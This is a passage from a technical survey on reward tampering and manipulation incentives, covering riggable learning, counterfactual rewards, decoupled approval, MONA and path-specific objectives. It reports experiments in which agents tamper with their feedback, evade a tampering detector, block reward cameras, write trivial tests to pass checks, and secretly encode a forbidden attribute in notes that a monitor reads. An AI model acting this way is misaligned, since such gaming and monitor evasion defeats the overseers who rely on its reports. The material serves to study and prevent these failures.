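The history then matters only as evidence about which environment the agent is in. A weaker condition, *unriggability*, requires that the expected reward function be the same whatever policy the agent follows.

Every uninfluenceable process is unriggable, but an unriggable process can still be manipulated. In one of their examples, a fair coin decides whether an agent plays white or black at chess, and the agent is rewarded if that side wins. Before the toss, the agent can swap the reward so that it earns a point if its own side loses. Whether or not it swaps, it has an even chance of ending up with the reward function that favors a white win, so the process is unriggable. The agent still does better to swap, because losing on purpose is much easier than winning.

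### Counterfactual rewards

Armstrong and colleagues also describe a way to make any learning process uninfluenceable. An agent told to maximise whatever reward someone will write down and put in an envelope an hour from now could write the note itself. If its task is instead to maximise the reward that someone *would have* written if nobody had switched the agent on, forging a note gains it nothing, because the forgery carries no information about what the person would have written.

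In general, the designer picks a fixed safe policy and defines the reward using the reward function that would have resulted if the agent had followed that policy. No arrow leads from the agent's real actions to this counterfactual function. The remaining incentive is again to gather information about what that function would have been.

Armstrong and colleagues tested the idea with Q-learning in a small grid, based on a child who asks its parents which career to pursue. Reaching the money gives a reward of 10 under the "banker" reward function, reaching the stethoscope gives 1 under the "doctor" function, and each move subtracts 0.1. The father is one square from the start and the mother is two. For the ordinary learner, the first parent it asks determines the reward function, and if it asks neither, the two functions are weighted equally. For the counterfactual learner, the correct function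 is the one the mother would name, because its safe policy is to go straight to her.

| What the parents would answer | What the ordinary learner does | Reward by its own reckoning | Reward by the mother's answer | Counterfactual learner's reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mother "banker", father "doctor" (known in advance) | asks the mother, takes the money | 9.5 | 9.5 | 9.9 |
| Both "doctor" (known in advance) | asks nobody, takes the money | 4.9 | −0.1 | 0.9 |
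| Each parent "banker" or "doctor", independently | asks the father, follows his answer | 5.2 | 2.45 | 5.0 |
| Both the same, "banker" or "doctor" | asks the father, follows his answer | 5.2 | 5.2 | 5.2 |

In the top row, the ordinary learner already knows what the mother will say but takes four extra moves to get her to say it. When it knows that both parents would say "doctor", it avoids them, because it would lose the half share of the banker reward if it heard their answer. When the parents answer independently, its learning process is unriggable, and it consults the father because he is closer. The ordinary process is uninfluenceable only in the bottom row, where the two learners behave alike.

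The counterfactual method has drawbacks. The agent needs a model of how its user would have behaved in a situation that never arose, and it may ignore a real correction if the user would not have made it under the safe policy. Armstrong and colleagues warn that a learning process that people can modify while it runs will almost certainly be riggable. Everitt and colleagues suggest a compromise in which the agent learns its reward by an uninfluenceable process but plans as though nobody will change that process. The agent then has no incentive to stop its users from replacing a process that starts to cause problems.

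### Rewards computed from beliefs

These methods protect the reward function but not its inputs. In a second version of the gridworld, the robot sees only four tiles at a time, and the reward function counts the diamonds in its latest view of the goal area. The robot can add fake diamonds to its view by visiting certain tiles. It gets the most reward by covering the whole view with fake diamonds and then looking at the goal area. If the robot uses the same camera to navigate, the fake diamonds partly blind it and make it harder to find its way. A separate camera for the reward function removes this drawback for the robot.

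Bill Hibbard proposed in 2012 that the reward should depend on what the agent believes about the state. Let $B_t$ be the agent's belief, which summarises its past observations and actions. This removes the arrow $O_t \to R_t$, so observations affect the reward only through $O_t \to B_t \to R_t$. If the agent predicts the world well, it knows that it taped a picture to the lens and does not conclude that a diamond has arrived, so it gets no reward for the picture.

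The graph alone does not establish this protection. The path

$$A_1 \to C_2 \to O_2 \to B_2 \to R_2$$

is still there, so the diagram still admits a control incentive on the camera. Indeed, a robot that earns reward when it is confident that a diamond is in place has a good reason to wipe a dirty lens. The belief-based reward changes which kind of influence pays, and it does so only if the agent's beliefs are accurate.

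The predictive model that turns observations into beliefs is also a target for tampering, because altering it could lead a robot to believe in diamonds that don't exist. Everitt and colleagues apply the same remedy as before, having the agent judge its plans by its current predictive model. An agent that anticipates later changes to that model may still have an incentive to prevent them, including useful retraining. Planning as though the current model will stay in use removes this incentive, because no path through the later models remains in the diagram.

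Even then, the reward function has to interpret the beliefs correctly. One model might represent 90% confidence that the world is in state 1 rather than state 2 as $(0.9, 0.1)$, while another represents the same belief as $(0.1, 0.9)$. In a neural network, the belief may be a long list of numbers with no obvious meaning. The agent could then earn unintended reward by entering belief states that the reward function misinterprets. The agent's beliefs also cannot reveal whether the task is complete if no observation ever does.

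### Decoupled approval

*Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval* (Uesato, Kumar et al., 2020) reports an early experiment on tampering by neural network agents. The agents learn from *approval*, a score that a supervisor gives an action after considering its long-term consequences. An agent can therefore maximise the score for its next action and ignore everything after it.

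Approval alone doesn't remove the incentive to tamper, because an action may corrupt its own score. Suppose working deserves a score of 1 and tampering deserves 0, but tampering adds 10 to the next score the agent receives. Tampering then scores 10 and working scores 1.

Decoupled approval draws two actions independently from the same policy. The agent carries out one and asks for approval of the other, and training reinforces only the action the agent asked about. If the policy tampers with probability $p$, the average score is $1 + 10p$ when the agent asks about working and $10p$ when it asks about tampering. Working scores 1 higher on average for any $p$, so training steadily reduces tampering.

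The general proof uses the same independence. For a policy $\pi$ in state $s$, let $k$ be the queried action, $\delta(s,k)$ its true approval and $c$ the corruption caused by the action actually taken. The policy-gradient method changes the policy's parameters in proportion to $(\delta(s,k) + c)\,\nabla \log \pi(k \mid s)$. Since $c$ does not depend on $k$, its average contribution is

$$\mathbb{E}[c] \cdot \mathbb{E}[\nabla \log \pi(k \mid s)] = 0.$$

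The last expectation is zero because the probabilities of all the actions must always add up to 1.

This proof holds only if the corruption adds the same amount to every score, whatever the agent asked about. Uesato and colleagues think this condition is too strong for many real settings. If tampering raised only the scores for questions about tampering, those questions would average $10p$ while questions about working stayed at 1. Training would then favour tampering once $p$ exceeded 0.1, although a policy that rarely tampered would still be safe.

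The path test does not fully account for decoupling. If we draw the choice of policy as the decision and the recorded score as the utility, the diagram still has a path through the corruption, and the policy with the highest recorded score is to tamper every time, which scores 10. Decoupled training does not move towards that policy, because its updates follow only the effect of the queried action. Uesato and colleagues conclude that the reward alone does not determine what a learning algorithm optimises. Developers who used decoupled training but then kept whichever finished agent had the highest recorded score could therefore still select one that tampers.

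In the experiment, agents collected apples in a simulated 3D room. The simulation stored each feedback score as the distance between two blocks, which the agents could push or throw. The approval scores came from a network trained on the true rewards, so they were accurate about the task but did not penalise tampering. An episode counted as tampering if the recorded feedback ever differed from the true feedback by more than 10. The results below are averages over two training runs.

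| Training method | Episodes with tampering | Average true return |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 78% | 1.0 |
| The same, with a penalty from a tampering detector | 84% | 1.2 |
| Approval of the action taken (Q-learning) | 26% | 9.5 |
| Decoupled approval (Q-learning) | 12% | 11.9 |
| Approval of the action taken (policy gradient) | 18% | 13.4 |
| Decoupled approval (policy gradient) | 6% | 13.7 |
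| Ordinary learning from feedback that the blocks cannot corrupt | 6% | 14.8 |

The agent in the last row gained nothing by moving the blocks, so its 6% measures accidental disturbance. Decoupled approval with policy gradients fell to the same level.

The agent that trained against the detector learned to move the two blocks alternately, a little at a time, and tampered without setting it off in 46% of episodes. The detector had caught every episode of tampering by an agent that had not trained against it.

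Most of the improvement came from approval and one-step optimisation, before any decoupling. The agents that learned from approval of their own actions still tampered when they came across a block on their way to the apples, but they did not seek blocks out. How much one-step optimisation helps therefore depends on whether the agent meets opportunities to tamper on its way to the intended goal. The experiment is also weak evidence about human supervisors, who would make mistakes and could not score actions over roughly 100 million steps.

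### One-step optimisation with far-sighted approval

*MONA* develops the one-step approach for agents whose plans people may not be able to follow. Its name stands for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". In each state $s$, training favours the action $a$ with the highest value of

$$r^I(s,a) + r^A(s,a),$$

where $r^I$ is the immediate reward and $r^A$ is an overseer's estimate of how much the action improves future prospects. The overseer has to make this estimate without seeing what the action actually leads to. No path then runs from the action through later states to the utility, so the agent has no control incentive on any later state or reward.

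The agent has a control incentive on the approval and might, for example, make a poor action look promising to the overseer. The paper's theorem also lists a control incentive on the current state, but the path test would not give that result for a state the agent observes before it acts. The discrepancy seems to arise because the paper informally explains a control incentive as a gain from controlling a variable directly, which is closer to value of control.

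One of the paper's three experiments tests sensor tampering. In a gridworld with movable blocks, a camera provides the information for the reward, and the agent is supposed to score with only one block. An agent trained with ordinary reinforcement learning blocks the camera and then scores twice, while one trained with MONA does not. The experiment uses a gridworld because it allows longer sequences of actions than would be practical with language models.

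Suppose, for illustration, that each score is worth 1 point. Blocking the camera earns nothing immediately but makes a second point possible later. An ordinary learner compares a total of 2 with blocking to 1 without, so it learns to block the camera. MONA gives that step only its immediate reward of 0 plus the overseer's approval. Training therefore gives the agent no reason to block the camera as long as the overseer sees no point in standing a block in front of it, even if they don't recognise the move as sabotage.

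The other two experiments used language models from Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash family on two-step tasks. In one, a model writes tests for a programming problem and then writes code to pass them. It earns reward for correct tests, but nobody checks whether they cover the problem well. With ordinary training, the model learned to write correct but trivial tests that almost any code would pass. Averaged over ten training runs, the ordinarily trained model earned more measured reward than the MONA model, but its code did worse on separate, high-quality tests.

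In the other task, a model decides on loan applications. The applicant's nationality affects how the loan performs, and a monitor checks the model's notes for any mention of it. Ordinary training produced notes that secretly encoded the nationality so the model could use it in the final decision, but MONA avoided this as well.

The protection requires that approval not depend on real outcomes. When it did depend on them, multi-step reward hacking could return even with one-step optimisation. In the diagram, this dependence adds an arrow from later states to the approval and restores the path, much as updating the click model did for the recommender.

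MONA loses performance when the overseer does not understand a good plan. In 2016, the Go program AlphaGo played a move against Lee Sedol that looked like a blunder to top players but later proved brilliant. An overseer would probably not have approved it in advance, so a MONA agent would have had no reason to learn it. More accurate approval reduces this loss, and the experiments showed that even noisy approval can work well. In early 2025, MONA's developers advised against using it on the systems of the time because the dangers it prevents were still limited. MONA also does not stop agents from learning single actions that get more reward than they deserve, such as giving an answer that flatters the user's opinions.

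### Rewarding answers that an evaluator has to judge

*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) studies such single actions when an agent answers questions about something its evaluator cannot observe. For example, a model reports whether a program is correct, and a human engineer decides whether to accept the report.

Let $Y$ be the truth, $E$ the evaluator's best guess about it and $D$ the agent's answer. The agent receives a reward of 1 if $D = E$ and 0 otherwise. In the diagram, $E$ and $D$ both have arrows into the utility, but no arrow leads from $D$ to $E$. The agent therefore has no control incentive on the evaluator's judgement, and there is no tampering path for a designer to remove. The remaining problem is what the answer responds to, since an *evaluation simulator* gives the answer it expects the evaluator to accept, while an honest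 agent gives the answer it considers most probable.

Suppose the engineer wrongly accepts faulty programs whenever they have neat comments, such programs make up 2% of the training data, and the agent can recognise them. An honest agent that always knows the truth earns 0.98 per question, while an evaluation simulator earns 1. This illustrates one of the paper's theorems: if the evaluator makes mistakes during training that the agent can learn to predict, every robustly capable agent is dishonest. An agent is "robustly capable" if its policy is optimal under every distribution of situations being considered. Occasional random mistakes may not have this effect, because the agent can't predict them.

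Training only on programs that the engineer judges correctly does not rule out the simulator. The honest agent and the simulator both earn 1 on every training question, so their rewards do not distinguish them. They behave differently only later, on programs that would fool the engineer. By the main theorem, if the evaluator is always right during training but would make mistakes in some other situation, a training strategy that is *indifferent* between robustly capable agents may produce the simulator.

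The argument depends mostly on the word "indifferent", which means that, for all the developers know, the training algorithm could output either agent. Given this assumption, the proof only has to show that both agents are optimal on the training data. The theorem gives no probability that training will produce the simulator. The paper's abstract states the result more broadly, for any feedback-based strategy that depends only on the agent's behaviour. But the theorem would not apply if the developers knew that the learning algorithm reliably favoured honest agents for some other reason, such as their being simpler, because the algorithm would then not be indifferent.

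Friedl and colleagues also assume that the agent and its developers describe the world with the same variables, that the agent is not mistaken about what it observes, and that each question is only about the value of a variable. The theorem about predictable mistakes also requires that the answer affect only the reward. Real answers often come with explanations that may persuade the evaluator. Such persuasion would add the arrow $D \to E$ and so create a control incentive on the evaluator's judgement.

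Neither theorem would apply if the evaluator were right in every situation, but people want such agents partly because the agents know things that no evaluator can check. It may be more practical to base feedback on the agent's internal workings as well as its answers, since an honest agent and a simulator could differ internally even when they behave identically. Friedl and colleagues list this as future work. It would require a method of reading an agent's beliefs that stays reliable even when training rewards the agent based on those readings.

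## Training objectives that ignore effects through the fragile variable

Using predicted clicks, using counterfactual rewards and judging plans by the current reward function are all ways of computing the reward as though the agent's action had not affected a particular variable. Farquhar and colleagues generalise this into the *path-specific objective*, which trains an agent on every effect of its actions except those that run through the fragile variable. It builds on Pearl's method of dividing up causal effects, which he developed with medical and legal questions in mind.

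### Dividing an effect by its paths

*Direct and Indirect Effects* (Pearl, 2001) considers a drug that gives some patients headaches, for which they take aspirin. The aspirin may also affect the disease or change how well the drug works. If the manufacturer finds a way to remove the headaches, it will want to know whether the drug will still work. A trial of the existing drug would not show this, because it measures the total effect, including whatever the aspirin contributes.

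Giving every patient the same dose of aspirin does not answer it either. Imagine a patient who takes aspirin only when on the drug, and for whom the drug works only in combination with aspirin. If everyone in the trial takes aspirin, the drug helps this patient. But without the headaches the patient would take no aspirin, and the drug would do nothing. To predict how the new drug will perform, we have to keep each patient's aspirin at the level that this particular patient would have taken without treatment. Pearl calls the result the natural direct effect. If $x$ is treatment, $x^*$ is no treatment, $Z$ is aspirin and $Y$ is recovery, its average is

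$$\mathbb{E}[Y_{x,\,Z_{x^*}}] - \mathbb{E}[Y_{x^*}].$$

Pearl extends the idea to any set of paths. We first choose a set $g$ of arrows that may carry the change from $x^*$ to $x$. Each variable's function then receives new values along the arrows in $g$. Along every other arrow, it receives the value that the input would have had under $x^*$. For a variable $i$ with function $f_i$, this gives

$$f_i^*(pa_i, u; g) = f_i\big(pa_i(g),\; pa_i(\bar g)_{x^*},\; u\big),$$

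where $pa_i(g)$ are the inputs that arrive along chosen arrows, $pa_i(\bar g)_{x^*}$ are the remaining inputs at their old values, and $u$ is the setting of the exogenous variables. The path-specific effect is the total effect of changing $x^*$ to $x$ in this altered model.

In the posts diagram, we can leave out the arrow $D \to X$ from the post to the user's later opinion. The click then depends on the new post and the opinion that the old post would have produced. For a user who starts out moderate, switching from a neutral post to a partisan one raises the click probability from 0.5 to 0.7, a total effect of $+0.2$. If the opinion stays as it would have been after the neutral post, the switch lowers the click probability to 0.3, so the path-specific effect is $0.3 - 0.5 = -0.2$. An agent trained on the total effect would make the switch, while one trained on the path-specific effect would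 not.

### From an effect to an objective

Farquhar and colleagues apply this to an agent that acts repeatedly in a world with a fragile part $Z$ and a robust part $S$. To score a candidate action $a$ at step $t$, a designer would

1. assume a policy $\pi$ for all later actions, namely the one the agent currently expects to follow;
2. choose a default action $\bar a$ and work out the values $\mathbf{Z}_{\bar a}$ that the fragile variable would take at every later step if the agent took $\bar a$;
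3. replace $\bar a$ with $a$ and let the robust part of the world respond, but supply the values from $\mathbf{Z}_{\bar a}$ wherever a function needs the fragile variable;
4. add up the resulting rewards.

In symbols, the score is

$$\mathcal{U}_{\pi,\,\mathbf{Z}_{\bar a},\,a}(\varepsilon),$$

averaged over the exogenous settings $\varepsilon$. Strictly speaking, the path-specific effect is this score minus the utility of the default action. The default's utility is the same for every candidate, so subtracting it does not change which action is best.

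The earlier example with the updated click model shows the difference over several rounds. With three rounds left, the agent converted a moderate user with its first post, because a partisan first post led to a total of 1.7 and a neutral one to 1.5. With a neutral default, the path-specific objective holds the user's opinion at "moderate" in all three rounds. A partisan first post now leads to only $0.3 + 0.5 + 0.5 = 1.3$, while a neutral one still leads to 1.5, so the agent chooses the neutral post.

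The agent redoes the calculation at each decision, starting from the user's current opinion. If a friend makes the user partisan after the first round, the agent shows partisan posts from then on. The updated click model also followed the user's opinion, but with that model the agent counted, at the first decision, rewards that depended on the opinion it was about to create.

### Why no control incentive remains

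The proof uses the path test. The fragile values come from the default action, so the candidate action cannot change them. From step $t$ onwards, this removes every arrow in the diagram from an action to the fragile part of the next state, and every arrow from the robust part to the fragile part. The second set must be removed because otherwise the agent could still influence opinions by first changing how often people visit. Without these arrows, no directed path leads from $A_t$ to any later $Z$. A control incentive requires such a path, so the altered diagram has no control incentive over any later $Z$.

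The conclusion applies to the altered diagram, although posts still change opinions in the real world. As with the Q-learner, the relevant diagram is the one in which training makes the agent optimal. An agent optimal for the path-specific objective is generally not optimal for actual clicks, so the diagram of actual clicks does not describe what the agent is trying to achieve.

Krueger, Maharaj and Leike call an incentive *present* if the behaviour would improve performance, and *hidden* if the learning algorithm cannot detect this. A path-specific objective hides an incentive that is still present. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (2023) likewise describes methods that hide incentives by optimising with a deliberately inaccurate causal model. The protection therefore covers only the processes that use the altered model, and later selection based on actual clicks could still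 reward conversion.

### The default action matters

The proof works for any default action, but the agent's behaviour depends on which one the designer picks. The table shows the scores in the posts example for a user who starts out moderate.

| Default | Opinion held at | Score of neutral post | Score of partisan post | Agent's choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| neutral post | moderate | 0.5 | 0.3 | neutral |
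| coin toss between the two | moderate or partisan, equally likely | 0.5 | 0.5 | either |
| partisan post | partisan | 0.5 | 0.7 | partisan |

Users who start out partisan stay partisan under every default, and the agent always shows them partisan posts. With a neutral default, the agent therefore behaves as it did under the predicted-clicks objective.

With a partisan default, the agent shows everyone partisan posts and converts every moderate, exactly like the original click-maximising agent. It still has no control incentive on opinions. It chooses partisan posts because its objective is calculated as if a moderate user will be partisan whichever post appears, and partisans prefer partisan posts. Converting the user is a side effect of that choice.

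A company could easily make this mistake. The most convenient default is whatever its existing recommender does, since the company already has data on it. If that recommender maximises clicks, the default is the partisan post.

An older proposal takes the default from the agent's own behaviour, so the designer doesn't have to choose one. Taylor (2016), in *Maximizing a quantity while ignoring effect through some channel*, formalises an idea of Chris Olah's. A policy is optimal if no other policy would earn more with the ignored variable's distribution held fixed at the one the first policy produces. For moderates in the posts example, this definition has three solutions, and it does not favour the one that leaves users alone. Always showing neutral posts is optimal given that readers stay moderate, always showing partisan posts is optimal given that readers become partisan, and choosing by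 coin toss is optimal because it makes the two posts equally good.

In Taylor's own example, the AI behaves oddly in a different way. It doesn't tamper with its shutdown button, but half the time it shuts down when nobody has asked it to. The AI can shut down immediately, press the button and then shut down, make 10 paperclips (which leads to someone pressing the button), or destroy the button and make 9. If nobody presses the button, its utility is the number of paperclips. If somebody does, its utility is 10 for shutting down immediately, 5 for pressing the button and then shutting down, and 0 otherwise. The only solution is to shut down immediately half the time and make 10 paperclips the other half. The button then gets pressed with probability 0.5, so both actions are worth 5, compared with 2.5 for pressing the button and 4.5 for destroying it.

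*A brief note on factoring out certain variables*, a reply to Taylor's post, instead suggests making the ignored variable artificially independent of the action. Someone then has to supply a probability distribution for that variable, which amounts to choosing a default.

### What experiments cannot determine

To compute a path-specific objective, the designer needs to know what would happen under a combination of circumstances that never occurs. For a single step, the designer can in principle learn this from experiments. In the posts example, one experiment would measure people's opinions after neutral posts. Another would set the post and the reader's opinion separately and measure clicks, though there may be no practical way to set opinions. Pearl proves that these results are enough when the exogenous variables are independent, as they are in a SCIM.

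Over several steps, experiments are generally not enough. Avin, Shpitser and Pearl (2005), in *Identifiability of Path-Specific Effects*, explain the obstacle with AZT, a drug for AIDS. In their model, AZT can cause pneumonia, which reduces survival directly and also leads doctors to prescribe antibiotics, which affect survival too. Suppose we want to know how AZT would affect survival if patients took the antibiotics they would have taken without AZT. We would need to know a patient's pneumonia status with AZT to determine its direct effect on survival, and their status without AZT to determine the prescription. No experiment can observe the same patient both with and without AZT.

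Avin and colleagues call a variable $W$ a *recanting witness* if the effect under study includes a path from the action to $W$ and a path from $W$ to the outcome, but excludes another path from $W$ to the outcome. They prove that experiments cannot identify the effect without further assumptions if there is a recanting witness, but can if there is none and the exogenous variables are independent. For instance, AZT also causes headaches, but in their model these affect survival only through painkillers. Experiments can therefore show what would happen if patients took AZT but used painkillers as though they had not.

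In a recommender that acts repeatedly, a user's loyalty can be a recanting witness. The first post affects whether the user comes back, which affects the reward both directly and through the user's later opinion. The objective includes the direct path and excludes the one through opinion.

An invented example, adapted from a pair of models in Avin and colleagues' proof, shows what goes wrong. Two platforms each have three equally common kinds of user, who respond to a first post as follows.

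| Kind of user | Platform A, neutral post | Platform A, partisan post | Platform B, neutral post | Platform B, partisan post |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | stays away | returns | returns | returns |
| 2 | returns | stays away | returns | stays away |
| 3 | returns | stays away | stays away | stays away |

On both platforms, two thirds of users return after a neutral post and one third return after a partisan post. Nobody can tell the three kinds of user apart, so every experiment gives the same results on both platforms. Suppose also that all users start out moderate, that those who return become partisan, and that users click in the second session if they are present and partisan.

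If the neutral post is the default, a partisan first post earns a second-session click only from users who both would return after the partisan post and would have become partisan after the neutral one. Platform A has no such users, while on platform B they are a third of all users. The neutral post gets two thirds of a click per user on either platform. If the partisan post also earns half a click more in the first session, it scores $0.5 + 0 = 0.5$ on platform A and $0.5 + 0.33 = 0.83$ on platform B, compared with 0.67 for the neutral post on the same scale. The path-specific objective therefore favors the neutral post on A and the partisan post on B, but no experiment can reveal which platform the designer has.

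A simulation avoids this problem because the designer can save the random draws and run the same simulated user twice. But the simulation's author has already decided, perhaps without noticing, whether its users are like those on platform A or platform B.

Some statisticians prefer to avoid nested counterfactuals. *An Interventionist Approach to Mediation Analysis* (2020) develops a theory in which future randomised trials could test claims about mediation. For Pearl's drug, such a trial might compare the original with a version that causes no headaches. The paper proves that this theory and the older one based on nested counterfactuals are closely linked except when there is a recanting witness, which is the case that matters for agents with long horizons.

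### Three substitutes

Farquhar and colleagues suggest three ways to approximate the values the fragile variable would have had.

The most principled option is a *policy baseline*. The designer picks a policy they trust, simulates how the fragile variable would evolve if the agent followed it, and uses those values. This requires a good simulation of the whole system. A *state baseline* instead uses a rule for how the fragile variable tends to change by itself, such as the usual drift of opinion over a month. The simplest option is a *fixed state*, which holds the variable at its current value. It suits variables that would not have changed much anyway and that the designer can record, which is easy for a reward function stored on a computer but much harder for a person's beliefs.

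Whichever substitute the designer uses must not depend on anything the candidate action affects. If a platform estimated users' "natural" opinions from a survey taken after they had read the post, the post would again affect the reward through those opinions. The substitute should also not depend on the policy the agent is learning, because the standard proofs that learning converges would no longer apply. In the extreme case, where the substitute is the value that the agent's own actions produce, the path-specific objective becomes the ordinary one again.

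An inaccurate substitute that meets the first condition still leaves the agent with no control incentive, because the error affects only which action looks best. But a more accurate substitute isn't always better for users. Suppose a moderate would become partisan with probability $q$ under the baseline. The partisan post scores $0.3 + 0.4q$, which exceeds the neutral post's 0.5 when $q > 0.5$. If 60% of moderates are about to become partisan anyway during an election campaign, an accurate state baseline gives the partisan post 0.54, so the agent shows it to every moderate, including the 40% who would otherwise stay moderate. The cruder fixed state gives the partisan post only 0.3, so the agent shows moderates the neutral post.

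### The barging experiment

Farquhar and colleagues first tested the method in a very small game. The agent's goal is to reach an ice cream before it melts. If it takes the long path, it arrives too late and gets at most a small reward. A person is standing on the short path, beside a river, and the agent can push them into the water. The fragile variable is the person's position.

| Action | Person on the path | Person in the river |
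|---|---|---|
| Take the long path | reward 1, game ends | reward 1, game ends |
| Take the short path | nothing happens | reward 10, game ends |
| Barge | person falls into the river, reward 0 | nothing happens |

An ordinary agent barges and then takes the short path. The path-specific agent uses a fixed state, so it evaluates every plan as though the person will stay where they are. The person is on the short path, and under this assumption barging would not move them, so the agent takes the long path.

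To judge the results, Farquhar and colleagues also computed a corrected return that subtracts 11 for barging. A designer could train on the corrected return in a game this simple, but the game represents cases where nobody can write such a penalty.

| Agent | Average reward | Average reward with barging penalised |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 10 | −1 |
| Path-specific | 1 | 1 |
| Path-specific, with a 10% chance of a random action at each step | 1.43 | 0.9 |

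In the last row, the agent occasionally barges by accident. At the next decision the person is already in the river, so the fixed state is "river", and the agent takes the short path for a reward of 10. The gap between the two averages implies that it barged in about one game in twenty. An agent that never took the short path would have received the same penalty for its accidents without the larger reward.

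Farquhar and colleagues consider this responsiveness desirable in many cases, because the agent adapts to changes in the fragile variable without trying to cause them. But if the game included an action for pulling the person out of the water, the objective would give the agent no reason to use it.

### The recommender experiment

In the second test, Farquhar and colleagues reran Krueger and colleagues' recommender simulation, in which selection can reward a network for having made its users more predictable. Farquhar and colleagues therefore applied the path-specific objective to the selection score.

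They tried all three substitutes. With the fixed state, a network's score is the number of clicks it would get if users still had their initial preferences. For the policy baseline, they simulated a recommender that chooses articles at random, and computed the score using the preferences users would have developed under it. For the state baseline, they assumed that each user's preference for their favourite type of article grows slightly stronger at every step.

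All three variants reduced the drift in users' preferences compared with ordinary selection, and the policy baseline did slightly better than the other two. Accuracy was similar with and without the path-specific score, and so was the rate of change in users' loyalty, which the experiment treated as robust. None added more than 15% to the training time.

Removing the incentive reduced performance very little in this simulation, whereas in the posts example it lost a fifth of the clicks, probably because the two systems differed in how much they could gain by changing people. Drift fell only partly, since even random recommendations change preferences in this simulation. Unlike the barging game, the simulation had no corrected return to compare against, because nobody could say which preferences the users ought to have ended up with.

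The experiment shows that the method can work when the designer knows the exact rules for how users change. A real platform would have to estimate those rules, after deciding which variables to include in the diagram and how to measure variables such as preferences.

### Earlier proposals as special cases

Farquhar and colleagues show that several earlier safety proposals amount to a path-specific objective with a particular substitute for the fragile variable.

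| Proposal | Fragile variable | What replaces its actual value | Difference from the general method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicted clicks | user's opinion | the original opinion (fixed state) | covers only users' preferences |
| Judging plans by the current reward function | reward function | the current function (fixed state) | covers only reward tampering |
| Counterfactual rewards | reward function | the function a safe policy would have led to (policy baseline) | assumes the function does not directly influence the rest of the state |
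| Decoupled approval | mechanism that produces the reward | its state after a separate draw from the agent's own policy | the default policy changes as the agent learns |
| Context swapping | users' preferences | preferences in another learner's environment | environments come round again and drift apart |
| Taylor's ignored channel | any chosen variable | its distribution under the agent's own policy | mostly single decisions, with no separate robust state |

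The classification shows that each method is safe only if the fragile variable is stable, because all of them leave the agent free to affect it by accident. The original papers did not acknowledge this assumption, which may be reasonable for a reward function on a well-isolated computer.

Decoupled approval is the loosest fit. Its default comes from the policy the agent is learning, so it violates the condition that the standard convergence proofs require and relies on a separate proof by Uesato and colleagues.

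The general method also clears up an ambiguity in the term "predicted clicks". *Discovering Agents* (Kenton et al., 2022) points out that the term could also describe the output of a click model trained on past behaviour, which may include the effect of posts on their readers. A path-specific objective defines the prediction as the click that would follow if the opinion stayed at its default value.

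### Alternatives and later work

A designer could instead penalise changes in the fragile variable. *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) argues that designers should estimate how a recommender would shift users' preferences before deploying it, and develops ways to penalise such shifts. In the posts example, any penalty above 0.2 clicks per converted user would make the neutral post the better choice for moderates. A penalty also discourages side effects, which a path-specific objective ignores.

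However, a penalty makes the reward depend on the user's opinion again. If it applied to every change, whatever the cause, the agent would gain by keeping a moderate user away from a persuasive friend. Farquhar and colleagues stress that their agent tries neither to keep the fragile variable constant nor to avoid influencing it. The designer of a penalty also has to decide which shifts are bad and how bad, a judgement that a path-specific objective is meant to avoid.

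Better causal estimates do not remove the incentive by themselves. *Breaking Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems with Causal Inference* (Krauth, Wang and Jordan, 2025) corrects for how a recommender's past choices distort the data it learns from. The method estimates how users would rate an item if the system recommended it, and improved recommendations in simulations. That estimate is a total effect. In the posts example, the corresponding figure for showing a partisan post to a moderate is 0.7, because it includes the conversion. An agent with the exact figure would still convert every moderate.

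*MONA* cuts more paths than a path-specific objective. It removes the paths through all later states, fragile or robust, so the designer doesn't have to identify the fragile variables or choose a default. Unlike a MONA agent, a path-specific agent can still plan many steps ahead to build loyalty or save bandwidth, but only if its designer has a causal model good enough to score those plans.

*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (2026) proposes a similarly broad separation for a system that only answers questions. Its training objective has a single minimum at the Bayesian posterior, meaning the probabilities that follow from the system's prior beliefs and data. Training must not reward or penalise the predictor for the real, predicted or desired consequences of deploying its answers. The rule also covers choosing which saved version of the predictor to keep, so it forbids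 the kind of selection that rewarded changing users in Krueger and colleagues' simulation. The rule is therefore stricter than a path-specific objective, which still rewards an agent for its effects on everything except the fragile variable.

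## Harm to fragile variables when no control incentive exists

An objective that ignores effects through a user's opinion gives the agent no reason either to change that opinion or to leave it alone. A variant of the posts example shows how much harm can remain.

Suppose the recommender cannot see users' original opinions, and users click on neutral posts with probability 0.4 instead of 0.5. The rest of the example is unchanged: 30% of users start out partisan, a partisan post makes any reader partisan, and the developers reward clicks predicted from each user's original opinion. Showing everyone partisan posts scores

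$$0.3 \times 0.7 + 0.7 \times 0.3 = 0.42,$$

while showing everyone neutral posts scores 0.40. The agent therefore shows everyone partisan posts, and the share of partisans rises from 30% to 100%, as it did when the reward was actual clicks.

The agent has no control incentive on the later opinion, because no path leads from that opinion to the reward. If partisan posts left every reader's opinion unchanged, the agent would still show them to everyone. It has to pick one kind of post for all its users, and partisans' strong preference for partisan posts over neutral ones outweighs moderates' mild dislike of partisan posts. The agent makes the same choice whenever more than a quarter of users start out partisan.

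In this variant, letting the agent see opinions would prevent the harm. The agent would show neutral posts to moderates, convert nobody and score 0.49. Hiding political opinions from a platform's recommender to protect users would therefore cause the conversions.

An agent that sees users' opinions can still do harm. Farquhar and colleagues consider the possibility that the content a user finds most interesting, given their present views, would also radicalise them. If moderates clicked on partisan posts with probability 0.6 while still moderate, an agent that saw every opinion would show them partisan posts under the predicted-clicks objective and convert them all.

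### Variables that share information with the reward

Stuart Armstrong and Rebecca Gorman argue in *Counterfactual control incentives* (2021) that this kind of influence can be systematic. Their argument concerns mutual information, which two variables have if learning one changes the probabilities of the other. In the variant above, the later opinion and the predicted clicks have mutual information because the post affects both. If the platform chose posts by coin toss, users who ended up partisan would average about 0.415 predicted clicks, compared with 0.40 for moderates. Neither variable affects the other, but an agent that raises predicted clicks also raises the number of partisans.

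The main example is a mobile game in which an agent chooses a new player's opponent and earns reward for purchases. The agent picks a stronger opponent who carries an expensive item. The new player loses, concludes that the item is the key to winning, and buys it. To remove the agent's incentive to mislead players, the designers instead reward it for the purchases a player would make if their ranking of the items had not changed.

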